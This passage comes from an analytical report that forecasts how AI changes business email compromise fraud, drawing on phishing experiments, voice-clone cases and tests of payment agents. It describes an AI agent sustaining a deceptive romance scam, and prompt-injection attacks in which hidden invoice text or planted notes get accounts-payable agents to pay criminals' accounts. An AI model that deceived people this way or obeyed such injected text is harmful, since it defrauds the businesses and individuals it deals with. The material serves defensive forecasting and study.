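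People's ratings of emails are consistent with their clicks. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written targeted emails as more realistic than known phishing emails (4.17 versus 3.77), and were less suspicious of the more personalised ones. Ratings are weaker evidence than clicks, however, because people judging emails for a study aren't busy doing their jobs.

These experiments measured clicks rather than payments, so their click rates can't serve as success rates in the loss formula. A click takes a second and seems harmless, while changing a supplier's bank details takes several steps and may lead to a callback. The ratio of click rates between two kinds of email is more useful, because a more convincing email should also get more payers to start processing a false request. The callback and the second approval come later, and a better email doesn't make the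 real supplier confirm the change.

### Filters that use the same models

Defenders can use language models too, and the evidence on filters is mixed. Czybik and colleagues tested a university's commercial spam filter, and it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. (They had told the filter to let the emails through during the experiment itself.) Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It caught every AI-written phishing email and 97% of all phishing emails. Checking a thousand emails cost between $3 and $9, depending on the model. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails that Heiding and colleagues had sent to real people.

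Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate could be as high as 15%, which would be too high for an accounts department to work with. Real messages about new bank details also look much like fraudulent ones. Filters of this kind could still cut the number of fraudulent requests that reach staff, so a forecast should allow for better defences as well as better attacks.

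### An automated conversation

BEC often takes several messages. The payer may ask for a purchase order number or ask why the supplier has changed banks, and a criminal who answers badly loses the payment. Gressel and colleagues tested how well a model sustains a conversation, though in a romance scam setting. For a week, 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners they believed to be human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with typing delays and small errors to make it seem human.

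On the seventh day, the agent and the human partners each asked participants to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the agent more and sent it most of their messages, and several described it as a good listener.

The result shows that a model can keep up a deception for days, but the size of the effect should not be applied to payment fraud. The human partners were university employees without a scammer's experience, the human and AI partners recommended different apps, and the difference between four and ten people is small. Warmth and attention also matter less to an accounts clerk than a correct order number. The agent's ability to keep replying and to remember earlier messages does transfer, and it would help a criminal answer routine questions from many companies at once.

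### A million emails in three days

In September, Microsoft (2026) described the clearest recent example of a mass campaign. Between August 3rd and 5th, its systems detected more than a million emails in which senders posing as chief executives and other senior managers told accounts payable staff to pay an invoice by ACH transfer. The invoice was for nearly $50,000, supposedly for a year's subscription to business software from ServiceNow. The emails also contained a detailed false invoice and a forged exchange between the executive and ServiceNow's president. About 88% of the emails went to the United States.

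The campaign combined two of the oldest kinds of BEC, impersonating an executive and sending a false supplier invoice. The email also included a forged exchange that would seem to answer an employee's questions about the purchase.

Microsoft found signs that the criminals had used generative AI to write the template, such as long explanatory comments in the emails' underlying code, but said that these did not establish how much of the content AI had produced. The names of the company and its executive changed from one target to the next, but the story and the invoice numbers stayed largely the same, a level of personalisation that ordinary mail-merge software could have produced. Some subject lines misspelled "payment". An agent that researched each company would have left fewer such clues, so the campaign is better evidence that criminals can send many emails with little effort than that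 they can automate skilled work.

Microsoft does not say how many companies paid. If one email in 1,000 had led to a payment, the criminals would have taken about $50 million, nearly as much as all BEC victims report to the FBI in an average week. At one in 10,000, they would have taken $5 million. The true rate could be even lower, because Microsoft's filters classified the emails as spam or malicious and removed some of them after delivery.

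Campaigns like this make the monthly number of attempts fluctuate. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million BEC attacks in the first quarter of 2026, most of them low-effort generic messages. The Hacker News (2026) reported over 3.5 million in January, over 3 million in February and over 4 million in March. The August campaign sent about a quarter of a typical month's volume in three days. But KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026) quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that BEC activity "largely returned to historical norms" after a brief surge in April. Writing tools had been cheap for more than two years by then, so low cost alone has not produced lasting growth in the volume that Microsoft detects.

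These counts also suggest how rarely a typical attempt succeeds. At the first quarter's pace, Microsoft would detect about 43 million attacks in a year, or about 1,700 for every BEC complaint the FBI received in 2025. The comparison is crude because Microsoft's count is worldwide but covers only its own customers, and many victims never complain to the FBI. Still, most attempts clearly bring in very little money, and doubling the number of generic messages would change losses far less than doubling the number of well-informed ones.

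### What AI companies see

AI companies can observe some criminals directly, because the criminals use their products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. Its members typed some prompts by hand and ran an automated chatbot, a combination that OpenAI called unusual.

In the summer OpenAI banned another group of accounts, probably run from the Cambodian border town of Poipet, after a tip from WhatsApp. *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the group used ChatGPT to invent identities, translate messages to victims and write advertisements. The group also used it for internal notices and to translate conversations among its own staff. OpenAI did not know the total losses, though some members of the group had mentioned victims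 who lost thousands of dollars.

Both networks used AI mainly to help people do work they were already doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had also found the previous October that criminals were adding AI to existing workflows "rather than building new workflows around AI". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

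These reports are a skewed sample because each company can report only the people it catches misusing its own models. They miss criminals who run downloaded models on private computers. The two Cambodian networks also targeted individuals, not company payments. Criminals have usually tried new methods on individuals before using them in BEC, so the semi-automated romance scam may be an early sign of what invoice fraud will look like, but it is not evidence that BEC rings already work this way.

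### When following up costs almost nothing

In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many email scammers claim to be from Nigeria when almost everyone has heard of that scam. He argued that sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to hours of correspondence. Most people who answered a believable email would become suspicious only after the scammer had spent time on them. An absurd email drives those people away at the start, so the few who reply are unusually likely to pay.

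Gressel and colleagues found that workers in the scam compounds similarly dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts, to save their time for better prospects.

The argument comes down to a simple comparison. Following up a reply is worthwhile if

chance of payment × amount > cost of the conversation

Suppose a scam brings in $2,000 per victim and costs $20 in labour per conversation. The scammer profits only if more than one conversation in 100 ends in a payment. If an agent cuts the cost to 20 cents, that threshold falls to one in 10,000. The scammer no longer needs an absurd opening message to screen out people who are unlikely to pay, and can write a plausible one and talk to everybody who answers. The number of victims rises, while the share of conversations that succeed falls.

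BEC differs because the sums are much larger. Heiding and colleagues' expert needed half an hour per email, which costs about $17 at the average American wage they used. If a successful request brings in $123,000, the mean loss in 2025, an email written by a person pays for itself even if only one in 7,000 works. At the average world wage of $2.25 an hour, one in 109,000 is enough. If every email also took ten hours of correspondence at the American wage, roughly one in 340 would have to work, but criminals spend that time only on payers who have replied. So for large invoices, the cost of labour doesn't explain why criminals didn't write to many more companies.

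Cheaper labour makes a bigger difference for small payments. A request for $2,000 that costs $17 to write has to succeed about once in 116 attempts to break even, while one that costs five cents has to succeed only once in 40,000. Agents should therefore push BEC towards smaller companies and smaller invoices that were previously not worth the effort. The rise in complaints and the fall in the mean loss since 2023 fit this prediction but don't prove it.

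Wages also understate what agents provide. A ring may be unable to hire someone who writes like an American finance director at the wages it normally pays, but an agent gives everyone in the ring that skill. This could raise success rates more for small or inexperienced rings than for established ones.

Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. In their model, a criminal who pays the world wage earns about $98 an hour using full automation and $1.20 using a human expert, if 2.35% of clicks lead to money. Building the software costs about $16,000, so the criminal needs roughly 10,000 targets to break even. But the model assumes a gain of $136 per successful email, borrows its conversion rates from legitimate marketing, and leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. It describes mass phishing for passwords or card details much better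 than BEC, where that step is most of the work.

### Whether receiving accounts set the limit

If labour didn't limit large invoice fraud, something else must have kept reported BEC between about 19,000 and 25,000 complaints a year since 2018. Possible limits include the checks payers make before sending money and the number of bank accounts fraudsters have to receive it. If accounts are the limit, extra emails will persuade more people to pay than a fraud ring can collect from.

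The frozen account in the Portland case and the faster growth of investment fraud, which often bypasses receiving banks, fit this view. But they don't show how much accounts matter compared with payers' checks.

The falling mean loss is weak evidence against a tight limit on bank accounts. A ring with too few accounts should save them for its largest payments, which would raise the mean. But the mean could also have fallen because more small frauds were reported. The August campaign gave different accounts to different targets, so at least that ring had several. This evidence is weak too, because Microsoft did not establish whether the accounts were still open.

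AI could ease the limit in two ways. One is to help criminals open accounts under false identities. Anthropic (2025) included a case of "synthetic identity services powered by AI" in its August misuse report, so such services exist, but we can't tell from one case how many accounts they have opened or how long those accounts lasted.

The other way is through conversation. Rings have long persuaded victims of romance scams to open accounts and pass on money, and the agent that Gressel and colleagues tested was good at building the trust this requires. Cheaper conversations could therefore increase the supply of accounts as well as the number of requests. This route seems more likely, because the account holder is a real person with genuine documents, who will pass a bank's identity checks.

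The people Gressel and colleagues interviewed did not expect syndicates to automate the handling of money. They said that senior staff handled the final extraction, and that syndicates considered tasks such as laundering too important to leave to software. Banks are also becoming more watchful, partly because of Nacha's new monitoring requirements. The supply of accounts will most likely grow, but more slowly than the number of messages.

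The growth of investment fraud gives a rough ceiling for the growth of BEC. Investment fraud complaints rose by 84% between 2023 and 2025, when fraudsters had plenty of labour and an easy way around receiving banks. At that pace, complaints would increase 2.5-fold in three years. BEC has neither advantage, so a forecast that AI will increase the number of paid requests more than 2.5-fold by 2028 needs a specific reason why BEC would grow faster than investment fraud.

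### Ranges for the forecast

The ranges below compare 2028 with 2025. An attempt is any fraudulent payment request sent to an organisation, including those that filters stop, so Microsoft's counts can serve as a rough check. The ranges cover the whole change, not only the part due to AI, because the record doesn't show which messages criminals would have sent anyway. They exclude faked voices, which affect the payer's checks and need a separate estimate.

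| Change from 2025 to 2028 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1.2 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.4 times | 0.7 times | 1.5 times |

The low figure for attempts is based on Microsoft's finding that volumes were back to normal by mid-2026, despite years of cheap writing tools. The high figure assumes that criminals make much fuller use of software that writes tailored emails for a few cents. It is still much smaller than the factor by which writing costs fell, because writing was only a small part of the cost of a large theft. The estimate of doubling is a judgement between the two.

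The high figure for the success rate starts from the experiment at the German university, where, on a fair comparison, AI personalisation nearly doubled clicks. The gain in payments should be smaller, because callbacks and second approvals still apply and some criminals were already using AI in 2025. In the low case, criminals send most of their extra messages to companies they would once have ignored, and mail filters improve. The success rate per attempt would then fall by more than half, even though each email was better written.

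The central figures together imply 1.4 times as many paid requests in 2028, or about 12% more each year. BEC complaints grew by about 7% a year between 2023 and 2025 and by 16% in 2025 alone, so the central case assumes no sharp break from recent growth. Nobody has directly measured the change in attempts or in their success rate, and other pairs of numbers would fit the record just as well. For example, if attempts tripled and the success rate halved, the number of payments would hardly differ from the central case.

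The worked forecast cannot draw the number of attempts and the success rate at random from their ranges, because the two are related. Five times as many attempts at 1.5 times the success rate would mean 7.5 times as many paid requests. That is three times the ceiling that investment fraud suggests, and criminals would need accounts to receive all the payments. If attempts rise fivefold, the forecast should use a success rate near the bottom of its range, which gives about twice as many paid requests. It should pair the highest success rate with a small increase in attempts, as would happen if fraud rings used agents to study fewer companies more closely.

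## Estimating what synthetic voice and video do to verification

A better-written email helps the criminal make the request, while synthetic voice helps at the next stage, when a payer hesitates and wants to hear from the person who seems to be asking. Forecasters therefore need to know what kind of confirmation the payer relies on and how much easier a copied voice makes it to fake.

### How software copies a voice

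Voice-cloning software learns from many hours of recordings how different speakers' voices vary. Given a short sample of a new voice, it computes a compact numerical description of that voice and generates new speech to match. Microsoft researchers showed in January 2023 that their VALL-E system could do this from a three-second recording. The head of a listed company has hours of recorded speech online from earnings calls and conference talks.

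A criminal can use a cloned voice on a live call in two ways. With text-to-speech, the software speaks words that someone types or a language model writes. With voice conversion, the criminal talks normally and the software changes the sound into the cloned voice almost at once. Conversion avoids awkward pauses but keeps much of the criminal's own rhythm and choice of words. Similar software can lay an executive's face over the criminal's on a webcam.

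Software can also run the whole call. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) describes agents that spoke to a victim and carried out the steps of a scam, such as a bank transfer. The agents succeeded in about 36% of attempts, at an average cost of 75 cents. The researchers played gullible victims themselves, so the success rate measures whether the agents could complete the steps, not whether they could persuade a wary accountant.

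A clone copies only the sound of a voice. The criminal still doesn't know what the executive knows, and doesn't control the executive's phone.

### How often listeners and software catch a clone

Mai and colleagues (2023) played English or Mandarin clips to 529 people, who recognised 73% of the fake ones. In later studies with better clones, listeners did worse. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. Lavan and colleagues (2025) found that people judged 58% of clones and 62% of recordings of real people to be human, so they were mostly guessing.

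Barrington and colleagues also asked listeners whether two clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same voice, they said yes about 80% of the time. This result is the more relevant one for payment fraud, because an employee on the phone is wondering whether the caller is the boss and probably isn't thinking about AI.

Payers could be better or worse at spotting a cloned voice than the people in these experiments. The participants knew they were listening for fakes, while an accounts clerk is busy with other work. But the clerk may know the boss's voice well and can ask the caller questions. In 2024 criminals sent employees of the security company Wiz a cloned voice message from its chief executive, Assaf Rappaport. Rappaport said staff noticed it sounded wrong because the criminals had copied his voice from a conference talk, and he speaks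 differently on stage. Clones have improved since these experiments, so the measured error rates are more likely too low than too high.

Detection software does well on the recordings its developers used for testing and much worse on new ones. For their test set, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that people had circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, the leading open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower than on earlier tests. Commercial products did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

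Because fake calls are rare, most alarms from even a good detector would be false. Suppose a company receives 2,000 calls about payments a year, two of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real calls. It will raise about 100 false alarms a year and, in most years, catch both fakes. About one alarm in 57 will be right, and staff will soon learn to ignore them. A detector can give staff a reason to phone back, but they can't rely on it to decide whether to pay.

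### Arup's video meeting

In early 2024 Hong Kong police described a fraud that cost a multinational company HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. The engineering firm Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the finance chief in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video meeting with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. Reassured, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts.

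The police said the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public footage and that the figures on screen hardly interacted with the employee. The meeting was a more polished version of the frozen-picture meetings the FBI had described two years earlier.

Arup's employee was rightly suspicious but was reassured by a meeting that the criminals had set up. The fraud came to light when the employee contacted head office. Doing so before the first transfer would very probably have saved the money.

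### Fideuram's two deceived officials

The Fideuram fraud is better documented, because an Italian court's seizure order describes it day by day. Fideuram is the private bank of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest lender. On February 23rd, 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that the message asked for urgent transfers to save a deal abroad.

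Molesini noticed that the number wasn't the one he had for Messina. According to *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which draws on the court order, the sender's familiar tone and references convinced him anyway. A man posing as a real lawyer at a large international firm then had him sign a confidentiality agreement and sent him a forged power of attorney and eleven payment instructions.

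The criminals had also sent a WhatsApp message to the next person in the chain, Fideuram's head of finance and treasury. Posing as Fideuram's chief executive, they told him that Molesini would soon be in touch about secret transfers. When Molesini contacted him, the request seemed to confirm the message. Two senior people at the bank were involved in the payment, but both were relying on what the same criminals had told them.

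| Date in February 2026 | Transfers | Destination | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23rd | 1 | Portugal | €5.0 million |
| 24th | 6 | Portugal | €47.6 million |
| 25th | 4 | Hong Kong | €42.6 million |

The Portuguese bank Banco BPI warned Fideuram on the 25th that the payments looked suspicious. Fideuram got back all the Hong Kong money, and BPI blocked another €13.1 million. About €39.5 million is missing. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that €53 million was recovered and €36 million is missing, and that Fideuram itself spotted the irregularities. By either account, more than half the money was stopped or returned, compared with an estimated 10% to 20% for BEC as a whole.

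Two unnamed sources quoted by Reuters say that the criminals used AI to copy the lawyer's voice on a phone call. It is unclear how much the copied voice helped them. If Molesini had never spoken to that lawyer, any confident stranger could have posed as him. The decisive failure came earlier, when Molesini saw an unfamiliar number and did not call Messina on the number he knew.

### The New York charges

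On November 5th, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the companies' losses at $129 million. Police arrested the men in Spain and Britain between June and September, and American requests to extradite them are pending. No court has tested the allegations. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment. The phrase "super intelligence" is the department's, and the indictment refers only to artificial intelligence, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*.

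Prosecutors say the group wrote to employees who could approve large payments, posing as their chief executive and asking for help with a confidential deal. In a phone or video call that followed, AI copied the executive's voice and sometimes face. The false executive then sent the employee to an outside lawyer, whom the group also played. Brinsa explains that the group generally used the names of real lawyers at leading firms, so an employee who searched for the name would have found an actual person.

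Much of this work was still manual. Soall mainly played British lawyers and had a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The script gave insider-trading rules as the reason for secrecy and included the reply "not yet" for employees who asked whether any colleague knew about the deal. Criminals were already posing as lawyers with secret business in 2015, long before they could clone a voice.

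*Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (ABC News, 2026) gives the losses of six victims, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. They total $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million. About 24 companies paid if the other victims' losses averaged the same, and about 100 if they averaged only $1 million. Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies, so at most 1% to 5% of them paid. That is a far higher success rate than that of the mass emails Microsoft counts, but it reflects the choice of targets and the personal attention as well as the synthetic voices.

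In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank authorised a fraudulent transfer of $2.85 million. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the operations department stopped it at the last moment, though the indictment doesn't explain what prompted the department to act. A month later the Rhode Island bank lost nearly the same sum. The two cases differed in that someone at the New York bank who had not been on the call could still hold the payment.

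### Attempts that failed earlier

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported that the executive then got a call in a voice that imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent well. The caller said he was using an unfamiliar number for secrecy. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days before, and the caller hung up.

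Two other companies described failed attempts that spring. An employee of the password company LastPass ignored calls, texts and a voicemail in the cloned voice of its chief executive because they came over WhatsApp, outside the company's usual channels, and the sender pressed for urgent action. At the advertising group WPP, criminals set up a Microsoft Teams meeting with a cloned voice and video footage of a senior executive, but did not deceive the manager they had targeted.

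The voice made the Ferrari executive suspicious, but he confirmed the fraud by asking about a book Vigna had recommended, which the caller couldn't name. This check is weaker against a criminal who has been reading the executive's email, which may well mention the book. The LastPass employee didn't need to judge the voice, because the contact came through a channel the company didn't normally use. Since 2022 the FBI has applied the same reasoning to video, advising companies to confirm any use of a meeting platform they don't normally use.

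These cases can't give a success rate, because companies choose whether to publicise an attempt they stopped, and many employees must have hung up. New methods have tended to appear first in fraud against individuals, whose losses from cloned voices are still small in the official figures. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 losses from distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at a little over $5 million.

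### Why a cloned voice doesn't defeat a callback

SecureWorld concludes from the FBI's report that neither a voice that sounds right nor a callback to a "known" number is reliable any longer. The listening experiments support the claim about voices, but the claim about callbacks doesn't follow, because even a perfect copy of the supplier's voice doesn't let a criminal answer calls to the supplier's number.

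None of the Arup, Fideuram or New York accounts describes a payer who called a number already on file and reached an impostor. This is limited evidence, since only some of the victims' stories are public. Stronger evidence is that the criminals put much of their effort into giving employees reasons not to check with anyone, which would be unnecessary if the fraud could withstand a check.

### How a callback can still fail

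The most common mistake is probably calling a phone number that came with the request. Because the employee places the call, it feels like a callback, but the criminal answers. The New York group allegedly relied on this mistake when it sent employees to its own lawyers. A cloned voice makes the trick more convincing if the payer knows the person who is supposed to answer.

A company can make the same mistake with a video call. In a separate case, the US Department of Justice alleges that senior staff of a telecommunications company had an impostor attend a former employee's exit interview. When the human resources department asked for a video call, they allegedly had him use AI to make himself look like the former employee. The department had requested the check, but it reached the supposed employee through the people accused of deceiving it.

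The number on file may also be false, as it probably was for some of the victims the FBI described in 2022. A criminal who gets into a payment system, as in the Portland case, could change the contact number along with the bank details. A payer who follows the callback procedure would then reach the criminal. Synthetic voice matters here mainly when the payer has spoken to the real contact before. When calling a large supplier, the payer may accept a stranger who claims to be from the accounts department.

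Diverting a phone line is harder, and victims report few SIM swaps. But a diverted line used to be of limited use to a criminal who sounded nothing like its owner, and now the criminal can clone the owner's voice. A payment of several million dollars could be worth the effort, so a forecast should allow for some growth in SIM swaps and other line diversion.

Sometimes the payer calls the right person, but the criminal has already fooled them. If Fideuram's head of finance had rung Molesini on his usual number, Molesini would have confirmed the transfers in good faith. Only a call to Messina could have exposed the fraud. A callback proves that the person called endorses the request, so it has to go to the person who supposedly first made it. For a change of bank details, that is the supplier, not the colleague who forwarded the supplier's email.

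The last failure is that nobody makes the callback. An employee who believes they have just spoken to the chief executive may think the checking is done, and a confidentiality agreement makes another call seem like a breach. This is probably how synthetic voice does the most damage to companies with a good written procedure, because a convincing fake call can persuade staff that the callback is unnecessary.

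### Ranges for the forecast

No published study compares payments with and without a cloned voice, so the ranges come from the steps above. The table follows 1,000 fraudulent requests that a payer has read and is inclined to take seriously. It compares a criminal who uses a synthetic voice with one who makes the same request by email and, if necessary, in an ordinary human voice. The counts are assumptions chosen to show how the multipliers arise.

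| Payer's practice | Paid without synthetic voice | Paid with synthetic voice | Central multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 800 | 880 | 1.1 | 1 to 1.25 |
| Inbound confirmation only | 200 | 600 | 3 | 1.5 to 6 |
| Callback policy, call skipped for one request in ten | 29 | 74 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| True callback, made every time | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 1 to 2 |

Payers who don't verify a request would usually have paid after the email alone, so adding a cloned voice can't increase the number who pay by much. If 800 out of 1,000 such payers already pay, a cloned voice can multiply that number by at most 1.25.

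For inbound confirmation, the central case assumes that one payer in five accepts a human impostor and three in five accept a cloned voice, which gives a multiplier of 3. The rate for clones is roughly the rate at which Lavan and colleagues' listeners mistook them for real people. If two payers in five accept the human impostor, perhaps because they barely know the executive, the multiplier falls to 1.5. If only one in ten does, it rises to 6.

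The estimate for true callbacks assumes that 2% of calls reach the criminal because of a false number or a diverted line, and that half of the payers on those calls accept a stranger's voice and three quarters accept a clone. These payers are less wary than those who receive a call, because they dialled the number themselves. Even if all of them accepted the clone, only 20 of the 1,000 requests would succeed.

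The third row describes most companies better than the fourth. Staff who skip the callback rely on inbound confirmation instead, so nearly all of the extra losses come from that tenth of requests. If the executive's cloned voice also persuades staff to skip twice as many callbacks, about 132 requests succeed and the multiplier reaches 4.5. The risk to a company with a callback policy could therefore more than double, but it would still pay fraudulent requests far less often than a company that trusts incoming calls.

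Synthetic voices may increase the amount stolen as well as the success rate. The six named victims in New York lost on average 43 times the mean BEC loss for 2025. Little of that gap can be attributed to the voices, because prosecutors tend to name the largest victims and the pretext of a company takeover suits large payments. But a criminal who can hold a live conversation as the chief executive can plausibly ask for more money than one who sends a false invoice.

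The multipliers apply only to requests that come with a synthetic voice, and most BEC is still carried out entirely by email. If requests that now account for 10% of payments came with a cloned voice by 2028, and the voice doubled their success rate, the total number of paid requests would rise by 10%.

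## Payments made by a company's own AI agents

Some companies now give parts of the payer's job to AI agents, which may never take the phone calls in which criminals use cloned voices to deceive people. The agents work from invoices, emails and company records, so a criminal has to deceive them in writing.

### What payer agents do

*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists eight accounts payable jobs for agents, including extracting the details from an invoice, checking them against orders and contracts, looking for duplicates, reconciling a supplier's statement with the company's books, and making the payment.

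Much of the checking is three-way matching, which compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. In a typical example from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, the agent gets six supplier invoices and may enter in the accounts only those that match on every line. Partway through, a delivery record changes because the company rejected some of the goods, and an invoice that matched before no longer does.

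Matching protects a company against overbilling and missing goods, but it does little against payment diversion. Adebiyi's victim owed the money, so the order, the delivery and the amount would all have matched. An agent would catch that fraud only if it also compared the bank account with the one in the supplier's record and stopped if they differed. Letting the agent update supplier records adds a risk, because a criminal who gets it to change the account once will pass every later comparison.

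There is no good public count of companies that let agents pay suppliers, because agents that handle invoices work inside companies' own systems. Researchers can more easily observe agents that buy data and online services for fractions of a cent. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) used records of 1,068 such payments. The median payment was $0.007, and a single agent made 82% of the payments.

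### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it doesn't reliably keep the two apart. In prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in a document, and the model follows them as if its owner had written them. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes an attack in which hidden text in an invoice makes the agent replace the supplier's account number with the criminal's, and the payment goes out because employees can't check every invoice by hand.

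A false explanation may mislead an agent as effectively as a hidden command. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a test in which an agent has to report suspicious invoices. A note planted among its reference files explains away mismatched account numbers as leftovers from a change of bank, much the same excuse that Studco's staff accepted in 2018. A filter that looks for commands might miss such a note.

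Criminals can also adapt to filters. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter that had removed a standard attack missed a rewritten version that looked like an ordinary bill, and the agent paid it.

One weakness can affect every company that uses the same product. Suppose 1,000 companies each receive ten false requests a year, and their clerks pay one request in 1,000. Together they make about ten false payments a year, and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose that all of them use the same agent, which refuses every false request in a normal year. Each year there is a 1% chance that a criminal finds a message that makes the agent pay, and sends it to every company before the developer fixes the fault. The long-run average is still ten false payments a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there are none and in the other there are 1,000. A forecaster could therefore learn little about the risk from several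 quiet years. But the criminal would need accounts to receive the 1,000 payments, and a shortage of them would probably limit the damage.

### Tests of agents that spend money

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The models succeeded in 94% of runs that mainly tested whether they could stay within a budget, but in only 66% of runs built around a dishonest seller. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks with a dishonest seller, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only seven of the 26 dishonest-seller tasks, so a company can't assume that an agent that does routine work well will resist fraud.

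Companies may choose weaker models to save money. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 25 of the 26 dishonest-seller tasks, but it cost $2.20 per question on the benchmark's separate research questions, compared with about 1.5 cents for Luna. The difference is trivial for a $50,000 invoice but not for a company that processes thousands of small ones.

These results apply only loosely to invoice fraud. Of the 141 successful tricks, 112 were attempts to charge twice or to charge more than the listed price. The trick closest to BEC, a payee made to resemble the right one, was among several that accounted for the other 29. BlockRun, the company that ran the test, also sells access to the models, and each model attempted each task once.

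*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to pay forbidden recipients. Contestants competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into breaking its rules, and Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models. Where the rules allowed payments only to named recipients, the models without any outside check paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about one in 550. Uchibeke repeated the test with a fixed check that compared each payment with the permitted payees and limits before it reached the payment tool. In 69,297 runs with this check, no money went to a forbidden recipient, and more than 25,000 permitted payments went through.

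Uchibeke's company develops the check, but the result is plausible because the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The check still needs a correct list of payees. A BEC criminal usually tries to get a false account onto that list, as in the Portland case, and if that succeeds, the check would approve the payment.

The successes behind the average of one in 550 were also unevenly spread. Two of the 790 contest sessions in this part of the test produced half of the forbidden payments. In one set of runs, nearly all of the successes came from a group of 103 attempts that used a forged receipt. A criminal who finds a method that works will repeat it, so the average over all attempts understates the danger from the best attackers.

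Srivastava and Paul tested software that monitors agents' payments for fraud. At a setting that flagged 6.5% of honest activity, it flagged only 6% of cases in which somebody had substituted the payee, which is no better than chance. It did equally badly on seven of the other 19 types of fraud. There were only 35 substitution cases, but the software would very likely miss most such cases in a larger sample too. It caught every case in which an agent's claimed identity differed from its verified one, because that takes only an exact comparison.

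Srivastava and Paul calculate that a human review of one payment costs about a dollar, or 143 times the median payment. That makes human review impractical for tiny purchases of data. For invoices, the cost of a review or even a phone call is negligible next to the payment.

### What the payment protocols prove

Technology companies and card networks have designed protocols that let an agent show it has permission to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses three digitally signed records, called mandates. The first covers what the user wants, the second the exact goods and price, and the third the user's permission to pay. Any change to a mandate after the user signs it can be detected, so a seller or bank can later prove who approved which purchase at what price.

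The signatures do not prove that the agent made a good choice. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent that followed Google's protocol, then hid instructions for it in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and every signature would still have been valid. The test used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may be better at resisting hidden instructions. In this version of the protocol, the user approves the purchase before paying, so an attentive person could catch the mistake.

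Under the x402 protocol, which the agents in Chen and colleagues' test used, a seller's server replies to a request with a price, and the agent pays before it receives anything. The payment record shows the amount and the receiving address, but the transfer is final even if the seller delivers nothing useful. The Universal Commerce Protocol separates the cart, the checkout and the order, so the buyer authorises a payment before any money moves. Visa and Mastercard have schemes that help a shop recognise an approved agent and connect it to a cardholder, but these are of limited use against BEC, where most payments go by wire or ACH.

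A signed mandate would help a company if it named a bank account that somebody had already confirmed with the supplier. If a criminal changed the account afterwards, the payment wouldn't match the mandate. But if the finance chief signed a mandate that already named the criminal's account, the protocol would record permission to pay the thief. That record could weaken the company's position in a dispute, because it would be evidence that the company authorised the payment.

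### The Binance theft

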